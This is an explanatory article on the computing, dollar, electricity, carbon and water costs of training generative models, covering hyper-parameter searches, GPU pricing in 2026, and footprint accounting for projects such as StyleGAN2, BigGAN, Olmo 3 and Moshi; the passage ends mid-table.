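# The training cost and environmental footprint of large generative models, and why repeated hyper-parameter searches become prohibitive

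## Generative models, training runs and hyper-parameters

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, sound or video resembling its training data. Training one takes specialised processors and a lot of electricity, and developers seldom get the model they want at the first attempt. The other attempts can use far more electricity than the final training run. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) report that training the final network for StyleGAN2, an image generator from the chip company NVIDIA, took 0.68 megawatt-hours, roughly half of one per cent of the 132 or so used by the whole project.

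### Training a generative model

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out random. At each step of training, the software feeds the network a batch of examples, computes a loss, which is a number that is high when the output is poor, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A big run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times or more. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the field, describes the goal of training a generative model as bringing the model's probability distribution close to that of the data, so that drawing from it yields new and realistic examples. Families of generative models differ mainly in how they turn that goal into a loss.

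Language models have the simplest training objective. Software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.25 for that token gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The product of these probabilities over all positions is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so training has one exact target. Chat assistants are then trained further on instructions and feedback, so a released assistant is the result of a sequence of runs.

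Diffusion models learn to undo damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed random noise into each training image in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the original remained, and trained a network to predict the noise. A shortcut keeps this cheap. The noisy image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows. Training can therefore jump to any step without working through the earlier ones, and the loss is just the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of the 1,000 steps. This recipe now underlies the leading generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative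 Models* (2026).

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the method, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks work on the same quantity,

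E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average over many examples. Training moves the discriminator's weights to raise this quantity and the generator's weights to lower it. In the ideal outcome the generated images match the data so well that the discriminator returns one half for everything.

### Balance and collapse in GANs

Training a language or diffusion model means minimising one loss for one network. A GAN has two networks, and each network's loss depends on the other's weights, which it cannot change. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs therefore describes the training as a game rather than an optimisation problem. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can reduce its loss by changing only its own weights. Small updates to each network are not guaranteed to reach it.

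GAN training commonly goes wrong in two ways. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it rejects every generated image with near certainty, the generator's loss goes flat, and the generator receives almost no signal about how to improve. If the generator trains too long against a fixed discriminator, it can map many different random inputs to the same output, a failure called mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues balanced the two networks by alternating k discriminator steps with one generator step, so even the first GAN recipe had a hyper-parameter to choose. They used k = 1, partly because it required the least computation.

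Training collapse is more drastic: the whole run breaks down, often after days of apparently good progress. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, encountered it while building BigGAN, an image generator from DeepMind. Their starting model, with 256 images per batch, lasted the full million steps. With 2,048 images per batch the results improved considerably, but the run collapsed at about step 732,000. Widening the network by half improved the results again, but the run collapsed earlier, at about step 295,000. They then tried a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. At the recommended strength, the penalty stopped the collapses but cut the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, by 45 per cent. In the end they let the runs collapse and kept copies of the weights saved shortly before.

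This may not be a permanent feature of GANs. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small GANs on a benchmark with 1,000 distinct kinds of image. Training diverged early with the type of loss used in the StyleGAN series, which penalises steep discriminator slopes on real images only. Adding a second penalty on generated images made training stable, and when the discriminator also compared real and generated images in pairs, the generator covered all 1,000 kinds. With that loss and a modernised network, they beat StyleGAN2 on pictures of faces. They still tuned the training settings of their final model, so a stable loss removes one reason for repeating runs but not all of them.

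### Weights and hyper-parameters

Training sets a model's weights, which number about 59 million across the two networks in the largest StyleGAN2 configuration. Hyper-parameters are settings that people choose before training starts.

| Hyper-parameter | What it controls | Choice in StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each step moves the weights | 0.002, fixed throughout |
| Batch size | How many examples go into each step | 32 images |
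| Regularisation weight | How strongly a penalty counts against the main loss | 10 for most runs, 100 for a few |
| Network width | How many numbers each layer computes side by side | Doubled in the higher-resolution layers |

The third row, the strength of the penalty that limits the discriminator's slope, matters most for cost. The best strength varied considerably between datasets, and was ten times as high for pictures of churches and horses as for cars. Karras and colleagues add that further tuning might have helped. A good setting from one project is therefore only a starting guess for the next.

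Hyper-parameters also depend on each other. When Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2 down to a bare network, removing one of its tricks forced them to lower the learning rate fifty-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.00005. Changing one component may therefore mean searching for the other hyper-parameters again. Ordinary training uses the loss to adjust the weights but not to choose hyper-parameters such as the batch size, so people usually have to train again with different values and compare the results.

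### Runs, searches, seeds and ablations

A training run is one attempt to train a model with one fixed set of choices, whether or not it finishes. A hyper-parameter search is a series of runs with different settings, and each run is called a trial. Brock and colleagues, for instance, tried a range of strengths for a second kind of penalty in BigGAN, applied to the generator, and settled on 0.0001.

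Even with every setting fixed, two runs with different random seeds give different results, because the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the examples and the noise. The effect can be as large as that of a design change. For one version of BigGAN, eight runs that differed only in their random starting point gave an average quality score of 9.54 (lower is better), with a spread of 0.62. A modified version averaged 9.18. This improvement of 0.36 is well within the original version's spread, so somebody who had trained each version once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, and a reliable comparison needs more runs of each.

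An ablation is a run with one component removed or altered, to measure what that component contributes. Ho and colleagues tested which loss suited their diffusion model, and whether the network should predict the noise or the average of the slightly less noisy image one step back. They report six combinations. Two were too unstable to train, and the other four scored 23.69, 13.51, 13.22 and 3.17 on a scale where lower is better. Others took up the method that scored 3.17, but only the other five results show that the choice mattered. Those runs were scientifically useful, but they used processors and electricity like any other run.

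The final run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces the released model. All other computation in a project (early exploration, searches, crashed runs, repeated seeds, ablations) is development compute. In the StyleGAN2 project, the final run used 0.68 megawatt-hours, and development compute used nearly all the rest of the project's electricity.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN variants from the literature on equal terms and found that most could reach similar scores given enough hyper-parameter tuning and random restarts. This suggests that some of the apparent improvements in algorithms in those years came from larger searches.

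### Units of cost, and a measure of quality

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once. It was designed to draw video-game scenes but also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. BigGAN ran on TPUs, chips that Google makes for neural networks. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour, and a GPU-year is 8,760 GPU-hours. The final StyleGAN2 network trained for nine days on eight GPUs, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Repeating the experiments of Lucic and colleagues takes about 6.85 GPU-years on a chip of that period.

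A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so researchers also count arithmetic operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. Multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 table of numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes about two million FLOPs. FLOPs measure an amount of work and are easily confused with FLOPS, or FLOPs per second, which measure a chip's speed.

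Electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, and a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Converting GPU-hours to kilowatt-hours requires knowing how much power the chips and the building around them draw.

None of these units says whether the money and power bought anything. For images, the usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, the scale behind the BigGAN and diffusion scores above. Software passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify pictures, and records the internal numbers that Inception computes for each one. It then summarises each set by its average μ and its covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together, and measures the distance between the real set r and the generated set g:

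FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give zero.

Evaluating a model also uses computing, and a hyper-parameter search has to evaluate every trial. *Jumping up and down* (2026), a paper on a new type of diffusion model, reports an FID of 2.07 on 50,000 generated images. Each image took 2,048 sampling steps, so at one pass through the network per step, generating the images for that score took about 100 million passes.

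FID is an imperfect measure of a generative model. Lucic and colleagues point out that a program that merely stored its training images would get a perfect FID. Karras and colleagues show two generators of cat pictures with the same FID of 8.53, one of which produces recognisably cat-shaped animals more often. They suspect that Inception is more sensitive to texture than to shape. FID also depends on the choice of reference images. The diffusion model of Ho and colleagues scores 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against images held back from training. The small gains in FID that a long search often yields may therefore bring no visible improvement.

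The gap between 0.68 and 132 megawatt-hours raises four questions: how much computing and hardware a single run requires, why the runs multiply, how much carbon and water the total electricity use accounts for, and who can still afford this kind of research.

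## What one training run costs in computing and hardware

Estimating the cost of one training run requires the number of arithmetic operations in the run, the speed the chips reach in practice, and the hourly price of a chip. The number of operations is easy to calculate for a language model, but speed and price vary so much that two reasonable estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of four.

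### Estimating a language-model run

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built mostly from large tables of weights. For a transformer,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights and the token count includes every repeat. The 6 comes from following one weight while one token passes through the network. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two FLOPs. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. At every layer this means one calculation for the layer's own weights and another to carry the gradient back to the layer before. Each costs about two FLOPs per weight, so the backward pass adds four.

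The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. This computation is small for short texts and grows with their length. The formula also overstates the computation for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, unless one counts only those weights.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²², FLOPs.

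The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022, can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second with 16-bit numbers. No real run gets near that peak, because the arithmetic circuits often stand idle while data travels from memory or from another chip. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves, and

GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that H800 chips run at 15 to 35 per cent utilisation during pretraining, the long main phase in which a model learns from raw text. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and chose a lower range than its usual one because the H800 has slower memory and links than the H100, though the same peak speed.

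The table applies that range to the example at two hourly prices for an H100. The lower, $2.82, is the market average for January 2026 in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The higher, $5.54, is the October list price per GPU for a cluster of 256 linked H100s in *AI cloud pricing*, the price page of the GPU rental company Lambda.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Days on 256 GPUs | Cost at $2.82 | Cost at $5.54 |
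|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 157,000 | 25.6 | $444,000 | $871,000 |
| 25% | 94,000 | 15.4 | $266,000 | $523,000 |
| 35% | 67,000 | 11.0 | $190,000 | $373,000 |

The highest estimate is 4.6 times the lowest, even though the model and data are the same in every row. Utilisation matters as much as price here, since raising it from 15 to 35 per cent cuts the bill by more than half. Lambda has a two-week minimum rental for these clusters, so a run that finishes in 11 days costs about $477,000 at the cluster price rather than $373,000, unless the team has other work for the last three days.

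The formula covers pretraining only. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model writes answers and training favours the better ones, uses less of the chips' capacity because much of the time goes on writing. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this phase in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so the figure is not settled.

### What a GPU-hour costs in 2026

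SemiAnalysis' composite index of H100 rental prices fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, and has barely moved since. But most rentals by value are contracts of several months or more, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The firm attributes the increase to demand from coding agents and open-weight models, and to a sharp rise in memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. By March, H100s for immediate use had sold out.

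List prices then rose too. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found rates between $1.99 and $12.29 an hour for nominally the same chip. The cheapest came from a marketplace of independent hosts and the most expensive from Microsoft's cloud. Lambda's rate for a server with eight H100s rose from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which covers chips that customers reserve and pay for in advance, listed the H100 at $4.72 to $5.19 in August and $5.97 by October.

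A newer chip can be cheaper per unit of work even at a higher hourly rate. NVIDIA's B200 has a little under 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Lambda charges 1.7 times as much for it, so it is the better buy for a run that can keep it busy. At AWS's August prices, the B200 cost about 2.4 times as much as the H100 and was no cheaper per unit of work.

The direction of prices became harder to read late in the year. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents were up over the year while the prices AI companies charge their users had plunged. In recent weeks, though, sellers have had unsold servers and rents have slipped, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Budgeting a run therefore requires a fresh quote, since a dollar figure without a date is nearly useless.

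### What sets the cost of an image GAN

The 6 × parameters × tokens rule does not apply to image GANs because their layers are mostly convolutions, which use the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the size of the image as well as the number of weights.

A layer with 3 × 3 grids of weights and 32 input and 32 output channels has only 9,216 weights. A channel is a sheet of numbers covering the picture. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the layer applies its weights at about a million positions, so the forward pass alone takes 19 billion FLOPs per image. A 3 × 3 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels at 64 × 64 pixels has 2.4 million weights and also takes 19 billion FLOPs.

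The match comes from the design of StyleGAN2, whose layers halve their channels each time the image's side length doubles beyond 64 pixels. Each doubling therefore adds a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, whereas in a network of constant width each new layer would need four times as much as the one before. Memory use still grows, because the 1024-pixel layer stores twice as many numbers as the 512-pixel one.

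Widening a network slows training for the same reason. Karras and colleagues report that StyleGAN2 trained at 61 images per second on eight V100s, NVIDIA's 2017 data-centre chip, and at 31 per second after they doubled the channels in the high-resolution layers. The full run on faces showed the discriminator 25 million real images, which takes a little over nine days at 31 per second. Training on pictures of horses needed 100 million images, but each was 256 × 256 pixels and took much less computation.

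Training a GAN takes more computation than training an ordinary network because it has two networks. Assume that the generator and the discriminator need equal computation, and that one forward pass through either takes one unit. Training an ordinary network of the same size on one image then takes three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A GAN's discriminator update takes seven: one to generate a fake image, two to judge the fake and the real one, and four for the backward passes. The generator update takes five, since the gradient must pass back through the discriminator to reach the generator. The total is twelve units, four times as many as for the ordinary network.

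The penalty on the discriminator's slope adds further computation. The software computes a gradient with respect to the image and then differentiates that gradient, which requires a second backward pass through the first. Karras and colleagues found that applying the penalty only once every 16 steps did not harm the results.

A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and modern chips process it faster. By Denain and Wu's figures, going down to 8 bits raises the H800's peak speed by a further 53 per cent. Lower precision can round very small gradients to zero, so engineers usually keep the most sensitive calculations at 32 bits.

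Published costs for GANs are often in GPU-years, which can be converted to days of training by multiplying by 365 and dividing by the number of GPUs. StyleGAN2 at 1024 × 1024 took 0.23 GPU-years, or about 10.5 days on eight V100s. Karras and colleagues elsewhere give nine days of training, so the higher figure may include the regular quality checks. StyleGAN3-R, a 2021 successor designed to handle rotation properly, took 0.30 GPU-years, or about 14 days.

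At Lambda's price of $0.79 an hour for a V100, these runs would now cost about $1,600 and $2,100. Time is a bigger obstacle than money for a single run of this kind, because these two would take 84 and 110 days on one V100.

### Memory, and the links between chips

Speed is useless if the model does not fit. During training a chip has to hold four things:

- the weights;
- a gradient for every weight;
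- the optimiser state, which the rule for updating the weights carries over from step to step (the widely used Adam rule keeps two running averages per weight);
- the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model at 32 bits takes 28 gigabytes of memory for the weights, 28 for the gradients and 56 for Adam's averages. That total of 112 gigabytes, not counting activations, exceeds the 80 gigabytes on an H100. A good gaming card can run the finished model, which takes only 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, but cannot train it.

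Engineers can reduce the memory that activations use by discarding most of them and recomputing them during the backward pass. This requires roughly one additional forward pass, so the 6 in the formula becomes about 8. The memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state is harder to reduce, and a model that does not fit on one chip has to be split across several.

A model can be split across chips in several ways. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer's tables into pieces, so the chips have to exchange results in the middle of each layer. Engineers normally keep this exchange inside one server, where the links are fastest. Sharding gives each chip a slice of everything. The chip fetches the remaining weights as it needs them, works on its own examples, and sends its gradients out at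 the end.

With sharding, the 7-billion-parameter model moves at least 28 gigabytes per chip at every step, half of it weights and half gradients, both at 16 bits. If each chip processes 32,768 tokens per step at 25 per cent utilisation, the arithmetic takes 5.6 seconds. The transfer takes about 0.6 seconds over the 50-gigabyte-per-second links common in dedicated H100 clusters, but 22 seconds over an ordinary 10-gigabit office network. If computing pauses during the slower transfer, utilisation drops from 25 per cent to 5, and the run takes five times as long on the same chips.

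GPUs cost more to rent when they are linked in a large cluster. Lambda charges $5.54 to $6.16 an hour for each H100 in a linked cluster of 16 or more, and $3.99 for each one in a stand-alone server of eight. Some of the difference reflects contract terms, but most of it pays for the ability to use the chips together on one model.

### Why small batches are not a free substitute

A smaller batch needs less memory for activations, which can help when training on modest hardware, but it increases the share of time spent on transfers. The 28 gigabytes in the example do not shrink with the batch, because the number of weights stays the same. If each chip processed 1,024 tokens per step instead of 32,768, even the fast cluster would spend about three quarters of its time on transfers.

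A small batch also gives a noisier gradient because it averages over fewer examples, and the noise usually requires a lower learning rate and more steps. Gradient accumulation avoids the extra noise by adding up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so a team with one eighth of the chips waits at least eight times as long.

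Batch size can strongly affect the quality of a GAN's results. In their work on BigGAN, Brock and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 images to 512, 1,024 and then 2,048, and the FID improved from 18.65 to 15.30, 14.88 and 12.39. They suggest that a larger batch covers more of the kinds of images in the dataset, which gives both networks better gradients.

To get those gains, Brock and colleagues trained on 128 to 512 cores of a Google TPU pod, a large cluster of linked chips, with more cores for higher resolutions. Most runs lasted one to two days, or roughly 3,000 to 25,000 core-hours each. The generator also relied on the links between chips, because one of its layers rescales numbers using their average across the batch, and the cores pooled those averages at every step. Gradient accumulation cannot fully reproduce this pooling.

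Brock later published a version for ordinary GPUs that accumulates eight batches of 256 images. A small laboratory can therefore train with the large batch, but each run of 150,000 steps takes 15 days on eight V100s.

The run with 2,048 images per batch had processed 1.5 billion images when it collapsed, compared with 256 million for the entire baseline run, which used 256 images per batch. A run that fails late has already used nearly all of its computing time. Brock and colleagues kept copies of the weights, which can rescue a model if its run was healthy until shortly before the end, but not if its settings were wrong from the start.

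### What frontier runs cost

The few frontier companies that do the largest training runs seldom publish what they spend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts cost estimates from Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The most expensive run by then had cost an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars (in 2023 prices), roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

At a rental price of $2.82 an hour, $300 million buys about 106 million H100-hours, or the use of about 44,000 chips for 100 days. At 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, that yields between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, around a thousand times as many as in the 7-billion-parameter example. The true figure is probably higher, because the rental price includes the owner's profit and newer chips do more work per dollar.

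Tenfold growth in a little over three years means that the cost has about doubled each year. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated growth of 2.4 times a year and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. That projection is now in some doubt. If the cost doubles each year, a record run of $500 million in July 2026 would lead to a billion-dollar run in mid-2027, but a record of $300 million would not do so until the spring of 2028. The published estimates are not precise enough to show which starting figure is closer.

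In the same study, hardware accounts for 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff for 29 to 49 per cent and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. An estimate that covers just chips and electricity therefore leaves out the cost of staff.

The time that frontier language models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs account for around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that, if a run would take more than about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with better tools. Epoch AI's central estimate is that frontier runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, more computing for one run has to come from using more or faster chips at once, which makes the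 links between them even more important.

Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* publishes dollar estimates of training costs and lists their limitations. The duration of a run is often unknown, so researchers work from chip-hours. The estimates count only the value the hardware loses during the run, which is far less than its purchase price. They also cover only the final run.

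The resulting ranges are wide. For Hailuo 02, the main video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, Denain and Wu put the cost of the final run between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. The range spans a factor of ten even though MiniMax had just disclosed, for a stock-market listing, its total spending on research computing.

Company totals are firmer, but they don't isolate the cost of a single run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum also pays for serving customers and for every experiment the company ran, so dividing it by the number of models released gives a poor estimate of what any one run cost.

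## From computing time to electricity, carbon and water

Converting GPU-hours into electricity, carbon and water takes only multiplication, but the factors are hard to determine. Published footprints often combine metered values, maximum values from data sheets and rough estimates.

### The calculation

electricity = GPU-hours × average power per GPU × server overhead × PUE

operational emissions = electricity × carbon intensity

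water = electricity × (on-site water factor + off-site water factor)

embodied emissions = GPU-hours × embodied emissions per GPU-hour

Server overhead covers the rest of the machine: processors, memory, fans and network cards. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power distribution add a fifth to the computing equipment's electricity use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, measured in CO2 equivalent (CO2e), which weights each gas by its warming effect over 100 years. Operational emissions come from running the hardware, and embodied emissions from making and transporting it.

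*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a full set of conversion factors for Olmo 3, a family of open language models that the Allen Institute for AI trained on H100s in Texas. The table applies these factors to 1,000 GPU-hours at 600 watts, a typical draw for an H100 under heavy load.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 0.6 kW | 600 kWh |
| Whole server | × 1.74 | 1,044 kWh |
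| Whole data centre (PUE) | × 1.2 | 1,253 kWh |
| Operational emissions | × 0.332 kg per kWh | 416 kg CO2e |
| Water | × 1.29 litres per kWh | 1,616 litres |
| Embodied emissions | 1,000 hours × 0.013 kg | 13 kg CO2e |

The GPUs use less than half of the electricity, so a footprint based on GPU power alone is too low by a factor of about two. Embodied emissions make up 3 per cent of the 429 kilograms.

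On a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the French one, the same job causes 63 kilograms of operational emissions. The 13 kilograms from manufacturing stay the same, so their share of the total rises to 17 per cent. The uncertainty in the manufacturing figure therefore matters more when electricity is cleaner.

### Measured power and rated power

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts. Morrison and colleagues measured their chips' power draw more than once a second and found that the average varied widely between stages of training.

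| Stage | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 |
| Reinforcement learning, GPUs that write answers | about 600 |
| Reinforcement learning, GPUs that update the weights | 130–220 |

The GPUs in the last row spent about three quarters of their time waiting for the others to finish writing. Using rated power would overstate energy use by roughly a tenth for pretraining, but by a factor of three to five for the waiting GPUs. Morrison and colleagues point out that Meta assumed full power throughout in its reports on its Llama models.

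Power draw is also a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip does. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens, ran at roughly 31 per cent of the H100's peak speed, as estimated by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The chips still drew 93 per cent of their rated power, partly because moving data also takes electricity.

Measurements are often missing for older projects. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, studied Moshi, a speech model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. The laboratory's logs recorded how long each run lasted and how many GPUs it used, but not the power, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed 95 per cent of rated power for every run. They acknowledge that this may be too high for debugging and early experiments. If the true average were 50 per cent, the project's estimated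 electricity use would fall by 27 per cent and its estimated total emissions by 18 per cent.

### The rest of the server and the building

Electricity would fall by only 27 per cent because López-Rauhut and colleagues treat the power of most other parts as constant. They start from NVIDIA's figure of 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s. They attribute 5,320 watts to the GPUs, 35 to the processors, 126 to the memory, and about 3,770 to the fans, network cards, disks and other parts. These add up to 1.74 times the GPU power, the same ratio that Morrison and colleagues took from Epoch AI.

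The two methods give similar estimates for a busy server, but not for a quiet one. For a GPU that draws 175 watts, the 1.74 multiplier adds 130 watts for the rest of the machine, while a constant load adds about 490 watts. Fans slow down when chips run cool, so the actual figure is probably in between. The electricity used by idle or waiting GPUs is therefore uncertain by up to a factor of two, which matters for projects with many stalled or badly configured runs.

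Moshi's developers used a data centre with a PUE of 1.25, and López-Rauhut and colleagues add another 11 per cent for the cluster's storage, networking and management equipment. One GPU-hour then takes 1.6 kilowatt-hours, compared with 1.25 kilowatt-hours in the example above. A PUE of 1.1 or 1.4 would have changed most of their totals by 8 to 12 per cent. PUE counts a server's own fans as computing equipment, so cooling may use more electricity than a low PUE suggests.

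### Average, hourly and purchased carbon intensity

A grid's carbon intensity changes through the day as solar, wind, gas and coal plants start and stop. An exact calculation multiplies each hour's electricity use by that hour's intensity and adds up the results. López-Rauhut and colleagues used the yearly average, which is accurate enough for a project that runs day and night for months.

Emissions from short runs can differ a lot from the average. Suppose a grid emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour at midday and 500 at night. The 1,000 GPU-hours in the example would then cause 125 kilograms of emissions at midday and 626 at night. A hyper-parameter search consists largely of separate trials, so it is easier to shift to hours with lower emissions than one long run is.

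Some researchers use marginal intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour from whichever power plants raise their output to meet extra demand. It is the better measure for estimating the emissions that one additional run causes, while average intensity is better for dividing a grid's existing emissions among its users. The two can differ widely on the same grid at the same moment.

Location-based accounting calculates a company's emissions from electricity using the carbon intensity of the local grid. Market-based accounting uses the company's contracts and certificates instead, so a firm that buys enough wind power certificates can report operational emissions close to zero while its servers run on the same electricity mix as its neighbours'. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* states that the company matched all its own electricity use with purchases of clean energy for the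 second year running. The figure of 0.332 kilograms in the Olmo 3 account came from the data centre's operator and its electricity supplier, Austin Energy, so it may partly reflect that supplier's contracts.

The choice of accounting method changes how much hardware manufacturing appears to matter. Under market-based accounting with full certificates, the example's 416 kilograms from electricity fall to zero, and the 13 kilograms from manufacturing become the entire footprint. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a study of Meta's computing that credited renewable electricity in this way put embodied carbon at about half of the total. Location-based figures are better for comparing training runs because they do not depend on who bought which certificates.

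### Water, and the trade-off between places

Water footprints count water that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source. Some data centres evaporate water on site to cool their equipment, and power plants consume water off site, mostly for cooling or through evaporation from reservoirs. The Texas data centre that trained Olmo 3 recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop, so its on-site factor is zero and power generation accounts for all 1,616 litres in the example.

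Moshi's data centre does consume some water, 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, but the French grid consumes 3.34 litres for every kilowatt-hour it supplies. By the formula that López-Rauhut and colleagues give, power plants account for about 94 per cent of the project's water. (A detailed table in their appendix appears to have the labels of these two rows swapped.)

They also calculated how much carbon the same project would have emitted and how much water it would have consumed in other countries. They changed only the national grid and kept the hardware, the cooling and the 5.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity the same. The figures below leave out embodied emissions.

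| Location | Grams CO2e per kWh | Litres per kWh | Emissions (tonnes) | Water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 35 | 4.94 | 183 | 26.9 |
| France | 41 | 3.34 | 213 | 18.5 |
| United States | 384 | 2.30 | 2,010 | 13.1 |
| Australia | 554 | 2.99 | 2,900 | 16.7 |
| China | 555 | 4.57 | 2,900 | 24.9 |
| Poland | 612 | 1.12 | 3,200 | 6.9 |

Sweden relies on hydroelectric power and France on nuclear power, which emit little carbon but are among the most water-intensive sources. Poland burns coal and gas, and has almost no hydroelectric or nuclear plants. Moving the project from Poland to Sweden would cut its operational emissions by a factor of 17 but nearly quadruple its water use, avoiding about 150 kilograms of CO2e for each extra cubic metre of water.

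The trade-off between carbon and water does not always hold. China's grid is both carbon-intensive and water-intensive, and López-Rauhut and colleagues found no overall correlation between the two across the six countries. The study's water figures are also uncertain, because its source counts wind and solar power as consuming no water, while other sources do not.

Carbon and water factors vary widely within a country. The Olmo 3 factors, 332 grams and 1.29 litres, are both below the American averages in the table, and the water factor is a little over half the average. The effects of water use are also local. A tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever a power plant emits it, but using a million litres of water matters far more in a dry region than in northern Sweden.

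### Emissions from making the hardware

The emissions from manufacturing a chip have to be shared out over the hours it works:

embodied emissions per GPU-hour = manufacturing emissions ÷ (lifetime in hours × share of lifetime in use)

López-Rauhut and colleagues use a figure of 270 kilograms for one H100, from a 2026 study by ADEME, the French environment agency. They assume the chip lasts four years and is in use 60 per cent of that time, or 21,024 hours. This gives 0.0128 kilograms per GPU-hour, almost the same as the 0.013 in the Olmo 3 account.

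The match is a coincidence. If Morrison and colleagues spread their figure over every hour of four years, 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour corresponds to about 455 kilograms per GPU, much more than 270. López-Rauhut and colleagues also count the rest of the server. They estimate that making one server with eight H100s emits about 5.4 tonnes, including 2.2 tonnes for the GPUs and 1.9 for the 32 memory modules. With everything included, embodied emissions come to 0.032 kilograms per GPU-hour, two and a half times the Olmo 3 figure.

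| Grid | Operational emissions of 1,000 GPU-hours | Embodied share at 0.013 kg per GPU-hour | Embodied share at 0.032 kg per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
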